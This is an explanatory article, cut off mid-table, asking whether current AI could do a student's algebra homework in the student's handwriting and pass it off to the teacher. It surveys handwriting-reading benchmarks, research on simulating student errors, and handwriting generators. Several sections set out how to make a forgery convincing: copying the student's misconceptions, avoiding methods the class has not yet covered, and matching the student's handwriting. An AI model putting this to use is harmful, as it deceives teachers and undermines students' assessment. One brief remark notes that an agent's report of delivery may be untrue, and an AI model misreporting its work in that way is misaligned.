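# Could current AI complete a handwritten homework assignment that fools a teacher?

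## What does the homework task ask for, and why use it as a test?

The handwritten homework task tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can take a school assignment and return a finished page, in ink and in a particular student's handwriting, that the student's teacher accepts as the student's own work. Since 1950, researchers have proposed similar everyday challenges as ways of telling whether a machine can do what people do, including holding a conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and doing a paid job. The homework task is smaller than most of these, but it has an unusual mix of requirements. A computer can handle some of it as text, but the system also has to make a physical object and convince a person who knows the student.

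Suppose a ninth-grader photographs an algebra worksheet. The photo is crooked, with a shadow over one corner, and the teacher has pencilled "skip" beside problem 7. The worksheet has ten problems, including one about a graph, and asks for full working on lined paper. The student gives an AI this photo and photos of three old homework pages, and asks it to do the homework so that it looks like the student's own and get it to the teacher by 8:30 tomorrow. This task is open-ended, meaning that it sets a goal without fixing the steps or the situations that may come up. The student doesn't say which pen to use, how many mistakes would look natural, or what to do about the corner in shadow.

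### The seven stages

The system first has to *read* the worksheet. It must find the problems in a crooked photograph, read every exponent and minus sign correctly, take values off the graph, and recognise that "skip" is an instruction and not part of problem 7. This requires visual perception and some understanding of what the marks on a school handout are for. The system then has to *solve* the nine remaining problems, which requires mathematical reasoning. Most people probably have this step in mind when they ask whether AI can do homework.

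To *phrase* the answers, the system has to write out the working as this student would. Ninth-graders use the methods their class has covered, skip some steps, write out others in too much detail, and repeat certain mistakes. A correct solution that used a method taught two years later would reveal that the student hadn't written it. The system therefore has to model one person from a small sample of their work. Imitating the student can conflict with the solving stage, because a student who usually gets seven out of ten should perhaps not get nine out of nine.

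The system must also *imitate the student's handwriting* from a few examples, including the letter shapes, slant and spacing, and how these vary, since nobody writes an "a" exactly the same way twice. If the student's three old pages contain no square root sign, the system has to work out how this student would draw one. The output may be a picture of the finished writing or a stroke path, which is the ordered positions of a pen tip, including where it lifts. A screen can show either, but a machine that writes with a pen needs the path.

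*Writing on paper* takes fine physical control. The pen has to press hard enough to leave a mark without tearing the paper, the writing has to sit on the printed lines, and a stroke can't be undone. *Delivering* the page takes planning and timely action, because the system has to get the right sheet to the right place before 8:30. It only has to upload a photograph if the class submits work through a website, but if the teacher collects paper, something or somebody has to travel to the school.

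Finally, the page has to *pass inspection*. The teacher marks it, may remember last week's homework, and may ask the student to redo problem 4 at the board. By then the system can no longer change the page, so at every earlier stage it has to foresee what this teacher will notice.

Errors carry forward from one stage to the next. If the system misreads a minus sign, it will solve the wrong problem, phrase the answer well and write it out in convincing handwriting. Small failure rates also compound. To use an invented success rate as an illustration, if each of the seven stages worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job would succeed about 48% of the time.

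### Three readings of "could AI do it?"

In the tool-chain reading, the student uses several tools in turn, pasting the photograph into a chatbot, feeding the answers to a program that imitates handwriting, loading a sheet into a pen plotter (a machine that moves a clamped pen over paper along programmed lines) and taking the result to school. In the agent reading, the student gives one instruction and an AI agent directs the same software and plotter. An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a browser, a computer or a robot. In the robot reading, a machine with cameras and an arm picks up an ordinary pen and does the whole assignment on ordinary paper. Such a machine is embodied, meaning that it acts in the physical world through sensors and moving parts. A basic plotter also has moving parts, but it can't sense whether there is paper under the pen.

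These readings can have different answers, and a distinction from J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI, helps explain why. His essay *AI*, for the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, divides intelligence into skills, which range from pouring coffee to integration by parts, and meta-skills, such as recognising which skill suits the moment and planning with it. In the tool-chain reading, the tools have the skills and the student supplies most of the meta-skills. The student chooses the programs, notices that the chatbot has answered problem 7 after all, and throws away the sheet on which the pen skipped. Success would show that tools with the necessary skills exist, but not whether any machine could have combined them.

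A system does the job end to end if it goes from the instruction to the finished result without a person doing or repairing any stage. The tool-chain reading rules this out by definition. For the agent and robot readings, the answer depends on the system boundary, meaning which people, tools and earlier engineering count as part of the system under test. Someone took the photographs, and someone may have put the pen in the clamp or spent a week tuning a handwriting program on this one student's pages. None of that is cheating in itself, but a claim of success is hard to interpret unless the people making it say what they counted as part of the system.

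Turing (1950) already faced this difficulty in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wanted to allow every kind of engineering technique in his test but exclude people born in the usual way. A team might still grow a complete human being from a single cell, which would meet those conditions but defeat their purpose, so he allowed only digital computers. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which an AI student joins a real high school class through a virtual classroom. The software need not process video or recognise speech. If necessary, hidden staff do that work, and the human students are not supposed to know about them. Earlier engineering can matter as much as hidden staff. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, points out that before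 Google's driverless car appeared to cope with the open road, the company had mapped almost every road in the country with high precision.

A model may also refuse the homework task even though it could do it. Its developer may have trained it to turn down requests to pass off its work as a student's. Such a refusal is evidence about the developer's rules, and the same model might do every stage for someone who asked for "a sample page in this handwriting style". Because the homework question is about ability, a fair test would record refusals separately from passes and failures. Likewise, an agent's acceptance of the job and its report that it delivered the page don't establish that it did.

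### Narrow systems and general competence

A narrow system is built or tuned for one kind of task, and its skill does not carry over to others. Adams and colleagues give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not apply that skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming by people. General competence is the ability to handle many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones, without being rebuilt for each. Descartes drew this contrast long before computers existed. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he argued that reason can be used in all kinds of situations, while each organ of a machine serves a particular action. He concluded that no machine could in practice have enough organs to cope with life as people do.

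Engineers can try to get around Descartes's objection by combining many specialised programs. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that joins the best narrow programs of the day. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most, and would not necessarily transfer what it learned in one field to another. Adams and colleagues call a similar design the "big switch statement", after the programming construct that picks one branch out of many. They worry that it could pass any test made up of a long list of tasks, though they concede that the separate programs might do a good deal of learning. In the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nils Nilsson (2008), one of the early leaders of AI research, surveyed game playing, speech recognition, robots and expert judgment, then asked students whether some combination of these skills would add up to human-level AI.

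Homework is exposed to this problem because it divides easily into separate steps. The solver can produce a text file, the handwriting program can convert it into a stroke path for the plotter, and a different team could build each piece without knowing about the others. How open-ended the task is therefore depends on how the testers run it. If the builders know the student, the worksheet and the brand of paper months ahead, it is an engineering exercise. Adams and colleagues recommend drawing the material from a moderately broad class, for instance an arbitrary textbook rather than one chosen in advance. The equivalent here would be a worksheet, a student and a desk that the builders had never seen.

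### Older tests of the same kind

MIRI lists four proposed tests for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with human-like breadth) in what seemed to be rising order of difficulty: Turing's conversation test, the coffee test, the robot college student and the employment test. The homework task has no obvious place in that order. It requires far less than earning a degree, but some of its requirements, such as convincingly imitating a specific person, appear in none of the four tests.

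Turing's version starts as a party game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. He wanted a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, so the interrogator may not see, touch or hear the players, and "cannot demand practical demonstrations". He wanted the answers written or, better still, typewritten. The homework task brings back handwriting, which Turing deliberately removed.

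Turing's paper mentions homework. Towards the end, he imagines a "child machine" that learns from a teacher and automatically carries out any command it classes as well established. His sample command is "Do your homework now". He chose it because a machine without limbs can only obey rather intellectual orders and could not, for example, fill the coal scuttle. Producing a page of ink in a student's own handwriting falls somewhere between an intellectual task and a physical one. In one of the paper's specimen exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, when the correct sum is 105721. A person might be just as slow and make the same kind of mistake, so a homework forger has reason to be slow and slightly wrong.

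Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, reports the complaint that Turing's conversation test is too oriented to language and lacks grounding in the physical world. Scientific American (2017) called passing it more a matter of deception than of true intelligence. The homework task answers the first complaint, at least partly, but not the second, since one of its stages is fooling somebody. Turing's interrogator knows that a game is on and can ask anything, while a teacher reads one fixed page in a pile of others, probably without suspicion, but has known the student for months. It is hard to say which of them is easier to fool. Turing's test includes a baseline, the rate of error when both players are human. A careful homework test would likewise need to measure how often the teacher doubts pages that the student really wrote.

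The coffee test is usually named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and grew out of a prediction he made. MIRI traces the prediction to a 2007 interview in *PC World*, in which he doubted that any robot would ever enter an unfamiliar house and brew a cup of coffee. Assembly Magazine has also reported that he challenged inventors to build a robot that could do it in his own house. Hall turned the remark into a test with rules at a 2009 workshop, which he described in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. The robot starts at the front door of a home whose occupant has no connection with the team. It must knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the occupant's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues, including Hall, published nearly the same rules in 2012, and roboticists have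 since attempted versions of the task.

Hall valued the coffee test because the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them". He also argued that economics makes the test hard to cheat. Most of the skills could be hand-coded, but if people wanted only coffee, it would be much cheaper to build a coffeemaker into the robot, so the only economical way to pass is to build a robot that can learn household chores in general. This argument doesn't apply well to homework, because a plotter with a good handwriting program is the equivalent of the built-in coffeemaker, and its work would satisfy the teacher. Hall's argument keeps some of its force only if the task is taken to require a robot that writes with an ordinary pen at an unfamiliar desk. The homework task also requires the teacher to believe that a particular student did the work, whereas the occupant in the coffee test only has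 to like the coffee.

Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who helped to organise the 2009 workshop, proposed the robot college student test. In the 2012 wording that MIRI quotes, a robot would have to enrol in a human university, take classes as humans do and get its degree. A degree requires a lot of homework, but also years of accumulated learning that a single worksheet does not test. The robot would not have to forge anything, though, because it enrols as itself and hands in its own work in its own handwriting.

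Nilsson's employment test is the broadest of the four. He proposed it in 2005 as a replacement for Turing's test, in an article that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length. AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction they could do acceptably would measure progress. His sample list runs from dishwasher and roofer's helper to paralegal and marriage counsellor, so it mixes physical and cognitive work as homework does, but on a much larger scale. MIRI notes that he later relaxed the test to require only that people be able to automate the jobs, not that machines actually do them. MIRI adds that probably no single human could pass vocational exams for the whole list.

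In most of those jobs, the employer mainly cares that the dishes are clean or the contract is sound. A teacher sets homework to find out what a student has learned, and a machine's work is worthless for that purpose, however good it is. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that tests designed for people are based on the assumption that the test-taker shares the basic features of human intelligence. A teacher who takes correct working on a worksheet as a sign of understanding relies on the same assumption.

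## Can AI read the assignment and answer it as this student would?

One program can attempt to read the worksheet, solve the problems and phrase the answers, because none of these steps needs pen or paper. The obvious choice is a multimodal model, a language model that accepts pictures as well as text. The student uploads the crooked photograph and the three old homework pages, types the request, and gets worked answers back as text.

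### From photograph to answer

The software first cuts the picture into small square patches. An image 1,120 pixels on each side yields 6,400 patches of 14 pixels on each side. A neural network called an encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes the marks in it. The encoder also relates the patches to one another, so the numbers for a small raised "2" reflect the "x" to its left. The system then converts these lists into the format it uses for words and puts them in one sequence with the student's typed request. The language model generates its answer from that sequence one word or part of a word at a time, calculating at each step how likely each possible next piece is.

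A model that takes in the page as an image doesn't have to transcribe it before solving the problems. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) found that, in grading handwritten physics solutions, models given the image directly did better than models given text extracted by a separate optical character recognition (OCR) program.

Direct reading can introduce errors, because a single calculation combines the evidence in the picture with patterns the model learned in training. Suppose a handwritten problem says 3x − 7 = 12 in faint pencil, and the 2 could pass for a 4. With a 4 the answer is 7, and with a 2 it is 19/3. School problems usually have tidy answers, so the model's training favours the 4. Such patterns improve accuracy overall because they are right more often than not, but they can cause misreadings when somebody has written something unusual or wrong.

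A symbol's position on the page also affects its meaning. When x is 3, 2ˣ⁺¹ equals 16 and 2ˣ + 1 equals 9, and the only difference on paper is how high the writer put the "+ 1". Crossed-out lines, arrows to the margin and working that continues in a second column cause similar trouble.

### Reading real school work

*WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu, 2026) tested how well 18 models could transcribe 500 images of handwritten documents, including class notes, homework, prescriptions and calligraphy. People transcribed the same images, with one attempt and no outside help. The scores below measure how closely each transcription matched the correct one, not the share of pages transcribed perfectly. Google makes the two Gemini models, Moonshot AI makes Kimi-K3 and Anthropic makes Claude.

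| Score out of 100 | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Kimi-K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running text | 69.9 | 75.7 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 46.7 |
| Formulas | 86.6 | 79.4 | 78.2 | 70.5 | 74.1 |
| Tables | 74.8 | 60.4 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 52.3 |
| Average | 77.1 | 71.9 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 57.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average of any model and beat the human readers on running text, but people did better on formulas and tables, where layout matters most. The results are only a rough guide to an English-language algebra class, since two thirds of the documents are in simplified Chinese and only 52 images contain formulas. They are also a poor guide to the worksheet, which is mostly printed. Zhang and colleagues cite a top score of 96.3 on OmniDocBench, a test of printed documents. For the ninth-grader's assignment, AI therefore has to read handwriting only in the teacher's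 pencilled "skip" and the three old homework pages.

The kind of error may matter more than the number. When human readers couldn't make out a word, they tended to write a question mark. On one doctor's note with three diagnoses, Gemini 3.1 Pro got the third right and replaced the other two with plausible bowel complaints. To measure this tendency to substitute plausible text, Zhang and colleagues used a separate language model to calculate whether each wrong reading was more predictable as text than the correct one. This was true of between 63% and 91% of the models' errors, compared with 49% of the human errors. The researchers caution that the method probably overstates the problem for formulas, because the notation models use for them is very predictable.

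*OmniHandwritingOCR* (Guo, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) tested 13 systems on material much closer to homework. Of its 77,572 images, about 30,500 come from more than 6,000 real mathematics answer sheets. The hardest group averages 13 lines of working per image. The reference transcriptions keep students' mistakes and omit whatever they crossed out, so a system loses marks for including a deleted line or correcting a wrong one. Performance dropped sharply on complicated multi-line working, and several models added corrections that were not on the page. The images were deliberately hard, though. For the part of the benchmark drawn from public collections, the researchers removed images that one strong model read easily.

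*The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured AI's tendency to tidy up wrong work. The study asked 11 models from 2025 questions, such as how many squares the student had drawn, about 2,030 images of real students' handwritten and hand-drawn mathematics. When the work contained an error, the models' accuracy on questions about what was on the page fell by about 6 to 10 percentage points, even when the researchers compared answers to the same problem.

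When one of the researchers redrew 336 of the responses neatly on a screen, scores generally rose but the gap between right and wrong work remained, so messy handwriting wasn't the main cause. The models' errors suggest that they sometimes give the correct solution instead of what the student wrote. In one case the student had drawn 12 squares and the model answered 9, the number in a correct solution. For the four models that Lucy and colleagues examined, between 29% and 35% of the misreadings of wrong work matched the correct solution in this way. The researchers suggest that this happens because developers train models mostly on correct mathematics and reward them for producing it.

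Models read simple arithmetic more easily than drawings. In *Seeing the Big Picture* (Jaffe, 2025), models marked 288 handwritten arithmetic answers from Ghanaian middle school students with 95% accuracy, close to human marking, but struggled with students' mathematical illustrations. *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise lists diagrams and graphs among the persistent difficulties in earlier grading projects. The worksheet's graph problem may therefore be difficult for a model, although a printed graph should be easier to read than a hand-drawn one.

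Handwriting makes some models less accurate even when the mathematics stays the same. In *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?*, Nath, Bathina and colleagues (2025) planted errors in more than 2,200 handwritten solutions, at the level of grades 7 to 12, and tested nine models on them. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected 77% of the errors, and some models did better when the same material was printed. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old. Zhang and colleagues' list of models ends in July 2026, and no comparable handwriting scores seem to have appeared for models released since then. A model from October 2026 may well read handwriting better than these scores indicate.

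### Solving the problems, and Karpathy's exam page

Solving ninth-grade algebra is probably the easiest part of the job once a system has read it correctly. A mathematics educator argues in Math Misery?'s *AI, Homework, and the Math Classroom* (2026) that chatbots can effectively solve all mathematics homework at practically any level. This is an opinion rather than a measured result, but it fits the direction of the field. The post also links to an OpenAI announcement that one of its models had disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry, which is far harder than anything on a school worksheet.

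AI can get the right answer and still show bad working. Modern Descartes' *Startup update 20* reports that Claude Sonnet 4, when used to write chemistry exam solutions for students, got the answer wrong about 5% of the time and gave a worthless explanation about 30% of the time. Checking and correcting the solutions took roughly four hours per exam. These are one person's estimates for a 2025 model, and the chemistry was harder than ninth-grade algebra. Bad explanations still matter here because the worksheet asks for full working and the teacher will read it.

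The best-known attempt to combine reading and solving came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla. On November 23, 2025, he posted a demonstration of Nano Banana Pro, a Google image generator. He gave it a picture of an exam page, and it returned an image of the page with the answers filled in. The questions were about chemistry, according to Blockchain.News' *Andrej Karpathy Demo* (2025), and the page included doodles and diagrams. At release, an ordinary-sized image cost 13.4 cents through Google's programming interface, according to software developer Simon Willison.

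*Gemini Nano Banana Pro AI Solves Exam Questions Directly on Images* (Blockchain.News, 2025) reports that another AI system, ChatGPT, judged the answers correct apart from the name given to the compound Se₂P₂ and the spelling of "thiocyanic acid". A second language model can miss the same mistakes as the first, so ChatGPT's approval is much weaker evidence than a chemistry teacher's marks would have been. The test also covered only a single page, which Karpathy had chosen to share. A day later, Karpathy (2025) told schools that students must learn to verify AI's answers because it is "a lot more fallible in a great variety of ways compared to calculators".

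The demonstration does show that one model can turn a picture of questions into a picture of answers without a person handling the steps in between. The Rundown AI's *Karpathy's advice for the AI classroom* credits the same model with mimicking students' handwriting, and NDTV's *AI Tool Solves Math Problems By Replicating Handwriting Accurately* reports a user's viral claim that it can, but mimicking handwriting is a separate skill and needs its own evidence. A real student might have misspelled the acid's name as Nano Banana Pro did, but the model did so by accident, and a convincing forgery needs the right kinds of mistakes in the right places.

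### What would this student write?

Even an algebra page contains some prose, such as a sentence explaining what the answer to a word problem means. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested whether language models can pick up an ordinary person's style from examples. The researchers gave a model several texts by one author and a summary of another text it hadn't been shown, then asked it to write that text as the author would have. Because the summary fixed the content, they could compare the style of the result with the original and with the author's writing in general. They concluded that models still struggle to imitate everyday authors, at least when nobody describes the style to them. A student who writes "so its 3 bc thats the middle" gives the model less to copy than a blogger does, but such a short sentence also leaves less room for mistakes in the imitation.

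Mathematical mistakes are harder to imitate than sentences because they usually follow their own logic. Kim (2026), in *Nobody Asked How I Got 5/7*, describes one that came up hundreds of times in nine years of teaching. Asked for 2/3 + 3/4, students add the top numbers, then the bottom numbers, and write 5/7, which a teacher would immediately recognise as a student's answer. The correct sum is 17/12. A system told to "make a mistake" might instead write 16/12, which is also wrong but looks like a slip by someone using the correct method.

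Models are much better at solving school mathematics problems than at making the mistakes students make. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) tested models on both solving questions and reproducing students' incorrect answers. One model scored 92.4% on solving and 66.3% on imitation, and another scored 74.1% and 40.6%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both strong models when OpenAI released them, also had trouble with the imitation. Extra training on generated examples of student errors helped a small open model do about as well as GPT-3.5-turbo or better, and come close to much larger models. According to *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), most earlier work on predicting students' mathematical errors has also relied on such training. Three old homework pages would be very little material for training a model on one student.

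An imitation also needs realistic errors. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) requires simulated mistakes by beginning programmers to be varied and to match mistakes that students really make. Those requirements make sense for imitating a whole class, but one student's errors may not be varied at all. If this ninth-grader believes that you add fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, the same error should turn up in every problem with fractions. A page with a different misconception in each problem would look like the work of several people.

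Language models have trouble maintaining a misconception. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) describes simulated students that dropped their assigned misconception at any sign of correction and recomputed the right answer. A real student often defends a mistaken idea, or applies the correction to one problem and repeats the error in the next. Nobody corrects the homework while the system is writing it, but many AI systems review their own work before returning it, and a check for mathematical errors could remove the deliberate ones.

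A correct answer can be as implausible as a student's work as a badly chosen wrong one. Suppose problem 4 asks for the highest point of the curve y = −x² + 6x − 5, and the class has learned to factor and knows that a parabola is symmetrical. A model without further instructions might use calculus, setting the slope, −2x + 6, to zero to get x = 3, then substituting that into the equation to get y = 4. The point (3, 4) is correct, but the class won't study calculus for at least two more years.

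With the methods from class, the student would factor the expression as −(x − 1)(x − 5), find that the curve crosses the horizontal axis at 1 and 5, and take the midpoint, 3. Substituting 3 gives 4 again. This working is longer and less elegant, but it is what the teacher expects. If the old pages show that this student tends to lose the minus sign when squaring, the last line becomes 9 + 18 − 5, and the student writes (3, 22). That answer would lose marks, but it might be the most convincing of the three as this student's work.

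On a test of mathematical ability, the calculus and factoring solutions would score equally, and (3, 22) would score lowest. For a forger, the calculus solution is the worst of the three. The usual way to improve a model is to reward it for correct answers, which does nothing to steer it away from calculus here and makes the sign error less likely.

Instructions can bring a model's answers partway toward the student's. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* that anyone simulating a learner has to specify what the learner knows at that moment, which strategies the learner can use, how the errors are structured, and whether teaching changes any of this. For the worksheet, that might mean telling the model to use factoring and symmetry, avoid anything from later courses, and drop a minus sign in about one square out of three. A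 current model could probably follow most of those instructions on a single page, though none of these studies tested exactly that.

The harder question is who would write the instructions. If the student types them in, a person has done much of the phrasing stage. If the model has to work them out from the three old pages, it must read this student's mistakes exactly as written, and Lucy and colleagues found that models are worst at reading work that contains mistakes. A model that reads the lost minus sign as present will infer that the student squares numbers correctly.

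## Can AI imitate one person's handwriting?

After the phrasing stage, the system has the text of every answer, perhaps with a minus sign left out on purpose, but not yet in anyone's handwriting. A handwriting generator takes text and one or more samples of a person's writing, and produces new writing in a similar style. Most research on these generators covers words and lines of ordinary prose, so the results apply only partly to a page of algebra.

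### A picture or a path

Some generators produce an image of the finished writing, and others produce a sequence of pen positions. Researchers usually call the image "offline" handwriting and the pen positions "online" handwriting, though neither term refers to the internet (Shin, Hong and Bak, 2026, *BoundInk*).

A picture of a handwritten x doesn't show whether the student drew two crossing diagonals or two curves placed back to back. A stroke path records this because it lists the points of each line in order, with a pen lift between the two lines.

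When only a picture of the handwriting is available, software can try to recover a path for the plotter by thinning each line to its centre and following it, but wherever lines cross, it has to guess which segments belong to the same stroke. If it guesses wrong on an x, the pen will draw two sharp corners where the student drew two straight lines.

The student's three old pages have the same limitation. They are photographs, so they show where the pen went but not the order or speed of its strokes. A system that generates a pen path in this student's handwriting has to infer both.

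### Predicting the next pen movement

*Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2013) describes a neural network that writes by predicting one pen movement at a time. The data came from 221 people who wrote on a whiteboard while an infrared device tracked the pen. Each recorded point has three numbers: how far the pen moved sideways, how far it moved up or down, and whether it then left the board. An average letter takes more than 25 points and an average line about 700, so the network needs a long memory to keep the slant and size steady, or to go back and dot an i after finishing the word.

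At most points several next movements are reasonable. The pen might continue the curve of a letter or turn into the next stroke, and the average of those two movements could be wrong for both. Graves's network describes the possibilities with a mixture of 20 Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clouds of probability:

p(Δ) = π₁N(Δ; μ₁, σ₁, ρ₁) + π₂N(Δ; μ₂, σ₂, ρ₂) + … + π₂₀N(Δ; μ₂₀, σ₂₀, ρ₂₀)

Here Δ is the next movement and each N is one cloud. The network calculates each cloud's centre μ, width and height σ, tilt ρ and weight π, as well as the probability that the pen lifts. The weights add up to 1. The program draws a movement at random from the combined distribution, feeds it back into the network and repeats. Because the draws are random, the program rarely writes a word the same way twice.

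To make the network write a chosen text, Graves added a soft-edged window that covers roughly one letter at a time. At each step the network calculates how far to slide the window, so it learns when to finish one letter and begin the next.

Graves could also make the network imitate a particular person without retraining it, using a method he called priming. He gave it a recording of someone's pen movements and the matching text, then had it write new text while the recording was still in its memory. The new writing kept the person's slant, size and tendency to join letters. Priming worked better with handwriting from the network's training data than with handwriting it hadn't been trained on. It also requires a recording of the pen movements, which the ninth-grader doesn't have.

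Graves reports that informal "blind taste tests" during his talks suggested that people couldn't tell at least some samples from real handwriting. The tests were about whether the writing looked human, not whether it looked like one person's. The network also made mistakes that a human writer wouldn't, such as missing or garbled letters, and made more of them in text with uncommon words.

Graves's network would have been useless for algebra because, through an oversight, he had replaced all the digits and most of the punctuation in its training text with one "non-letter" label. When the text called for such a symbol, the network sometimes inferred the right one from context and otherwise picked at random. It could have written 19/3 as almost any string of digits and marks.

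Graves found that he could make the writing easier to read by reducing the randomness of the draws. A setting b multiplies the spread of every Gaussian by e⁻ᵇ, so b = 1 shrinks each spread to about 37% of its former size, and a second formula gives more weight to the Gaussians that already have the most. As b rises, the samples become more legible and more alike. When Graves combined this with priming, he got a cleaned-up version of the person's writing, with the same slant but smoother and more regular strokes. A teacher who knows the student's writing might wonder why it had suddenly improved.

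Legibility and likeness still conflict in newer systems. *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that tuning a generator on people's preferences among writing samples made its characters more stable and readable. The tuned model kept the style of ordinary pen and marker writing but lost some of the style of brushwork and other highly varied writing. Such tuning would probably do little harm to an imitation of neat, even handwriting, but it might remove the features that a teacher recognises in a student's wild handwriting.

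### Copying a writer from a few images

Later researchers wanted to imitate a writer from images alone. *InkShield* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main approaches. GANwriting (2020) is a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and training improves both. HWT (2021) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to pick out local details and overall patterns from several samples. DiffusionPen (2024) is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the text and five samples of the writer's style. One-DM (2024) needs only one sample, and DiffBrush (2025) extended this approach from isolated words to whole lines.

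An imitation made from a single sample isn't necessarily good. Xiong and colleagues measured how well One-DM copied people's handwriting while testing a way to protect it from forgers, which makes faint changes to the edges of the strokes before the owner puts an image online. Two automatic evaluators compared each imitation with the writing of many people and ranked the most likely writers. When the samples were unprotected, the evaluators ranked the intended writer first only 11.94% of the time on average, and among the first five 36.52% of the time. The protection cut these figures to 2.03% and 8.79%.

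The experiment was strict, because the generator worked from a single image and the evaluators had to identify one writer among many. Three full pages would give a generator more to copy, and a teacher who reads a name on the sheet doesn't have to pick the writer from many candidates. Still, most of the imitations captured too little of the writer's style for a program to recognise it, even though they were based on genuine handwriting samples, so a page can look convincingly handwritten without matching the student's own handwriting.

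Most of these generators produce pictures, but *DiffInk* (2025) uses diffusion to produce stroke paths. BoundInk, a system by Shin and colleagues, also produces a path and takes images as style references, which is the combination the homework task needs. Like Graves's network, it predicts pen movements with 20 Gaussians, but its training also targets the boundaries between letters. The training data marks where a letter ends while the pen stays down, and the training penalises a letter that sits too high or too low beside its neighbour. Training starts with single letters, then moves to pairs and then to sentences.

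In blind comparisons with the output of earlier generators, people preferred BoundInk's output in 78.0% to 82.6% of their judgments about joins, spacing and likeness to the writer's handwriting. This shows progress, but not that BoundInk can forge someone's handwriting, because people could prefer its imitation and still find it obvious.

### How HandwritingAgent works

All the systems above learned from large collections of handwriting. *HandwritingAgent* (Sesay, Yu and Karlsson, 2026) instead uses a general language model with no additional training on handwriting styles. The system takes a picture of someone's writing and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs a stroke path. The experiments used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also had the best average score in Zhang and colleagues' test of reading handwriting.

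First, the software converts the picture of the sample to shades of grey, isolates the ink, and cuts the writing into characters or words. The language model then labels the pieces. If the sample contains "3x", the system has to find where the 3 stops and the x begins, and label each correctly. Sesay and colleagues acknowledge that this often goes wrong with cursive writing, where one stroke can run through several letters. The agent tries to adjust the boundaries before labelling. A user can also correct them by hand on a canvas, but then the system would no longer be doing the homework end to end.

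The labelled pieces go into a glyph bank, which records the stroke shapes of this writer's characters. The agent bases each character it writes on the writer's own version. If the bank lacks a character, the agent adapts the slant, proportions and curvature of a standard version to match the rest. It would do this for the square root sign, which doesn't appear in the ninth-grader's old pages. The result might look plausible, but the sample can't confirm that this student draws the sign that way.

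Before writing, the model produces a plan in words, based on the slant, spacing and stroke patterns in the sample. It then writes each character as an ordered list of points on a grid. The software joins the points with cubic Bézier curves, which are smooth curves that four points define:

B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²tP₁ + 3(1 − t)t²P₂ + t³P₃, for t from 0 to 1

The curve starts at P₀ when t is 0 and ends at P₃ when t is 1. P₁ and P₂ pull the curve towards them, but it usually doesn't touch them. Suppose P₀ is (0, 0), P₁ is (0, 4), P₂ is (4, 4) and P₃ is (4, 0). At t = ½, the four weights are ⅛, ⅜, ⅜ and ⅛, so the pen is at (2, 3). The curve is an arch, like the top of an n, and moving P₁ to the left would make it lean.

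The finished file stores each stroke as a curve in a standard vector format, with the order of the points and their relative timing. A person can open the file and move a single stroke, which is much harder in an image made of pixels. When the system starts from a photograph, the model has to generate the order and timing itself, because a photograph contains neither.

### What the scores mean

Sesay and colleagues compared HandwritingAgent's imitations with those of six other generators on four measures. They used 250 line samples and 250 word samples from IAM, a widely used collection of English handwriting, with eight writers in each set.

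SSIM, the structural similarity measure, compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images, and a score of 1 means they are identical. The character error difference measures readability as the gap between a text-recognition program's error rates on real and generated writing. If the program misread 5% of the characters in real lines, a difference of 0.36 would mean it misread about 41% in the generated ones. A plain error rate would be less fair because recognition programs also misread genuine handwriting. *Diffusion-Based Ukrainian Handwritten Text Generation with Cross-Domain Style Transfer* (2026) cautions that its own error rates overstate the generator's mistakes for this reason.

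FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two whole sets of images. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the calculation treats the real and generated sets as two Gaussian clouds with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, which describe how the numbers vary together:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term grows when the averages differ, and the second grows when the variation differs. Tr is the sum of the entries along a matrix's diagonal. Handwriting distance (HWD) also compares numbers from a neural network, but it uses one designed to represent handwriting style. Lower scores are better for FID, HWD and the character error difference.

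| Measure | Lines: HandwritingAgent | Lines: best rival | Words: HandwritingAgent | Words: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.72 (Emuru) | 0.63 | 0.58 (DiffusionPen) |
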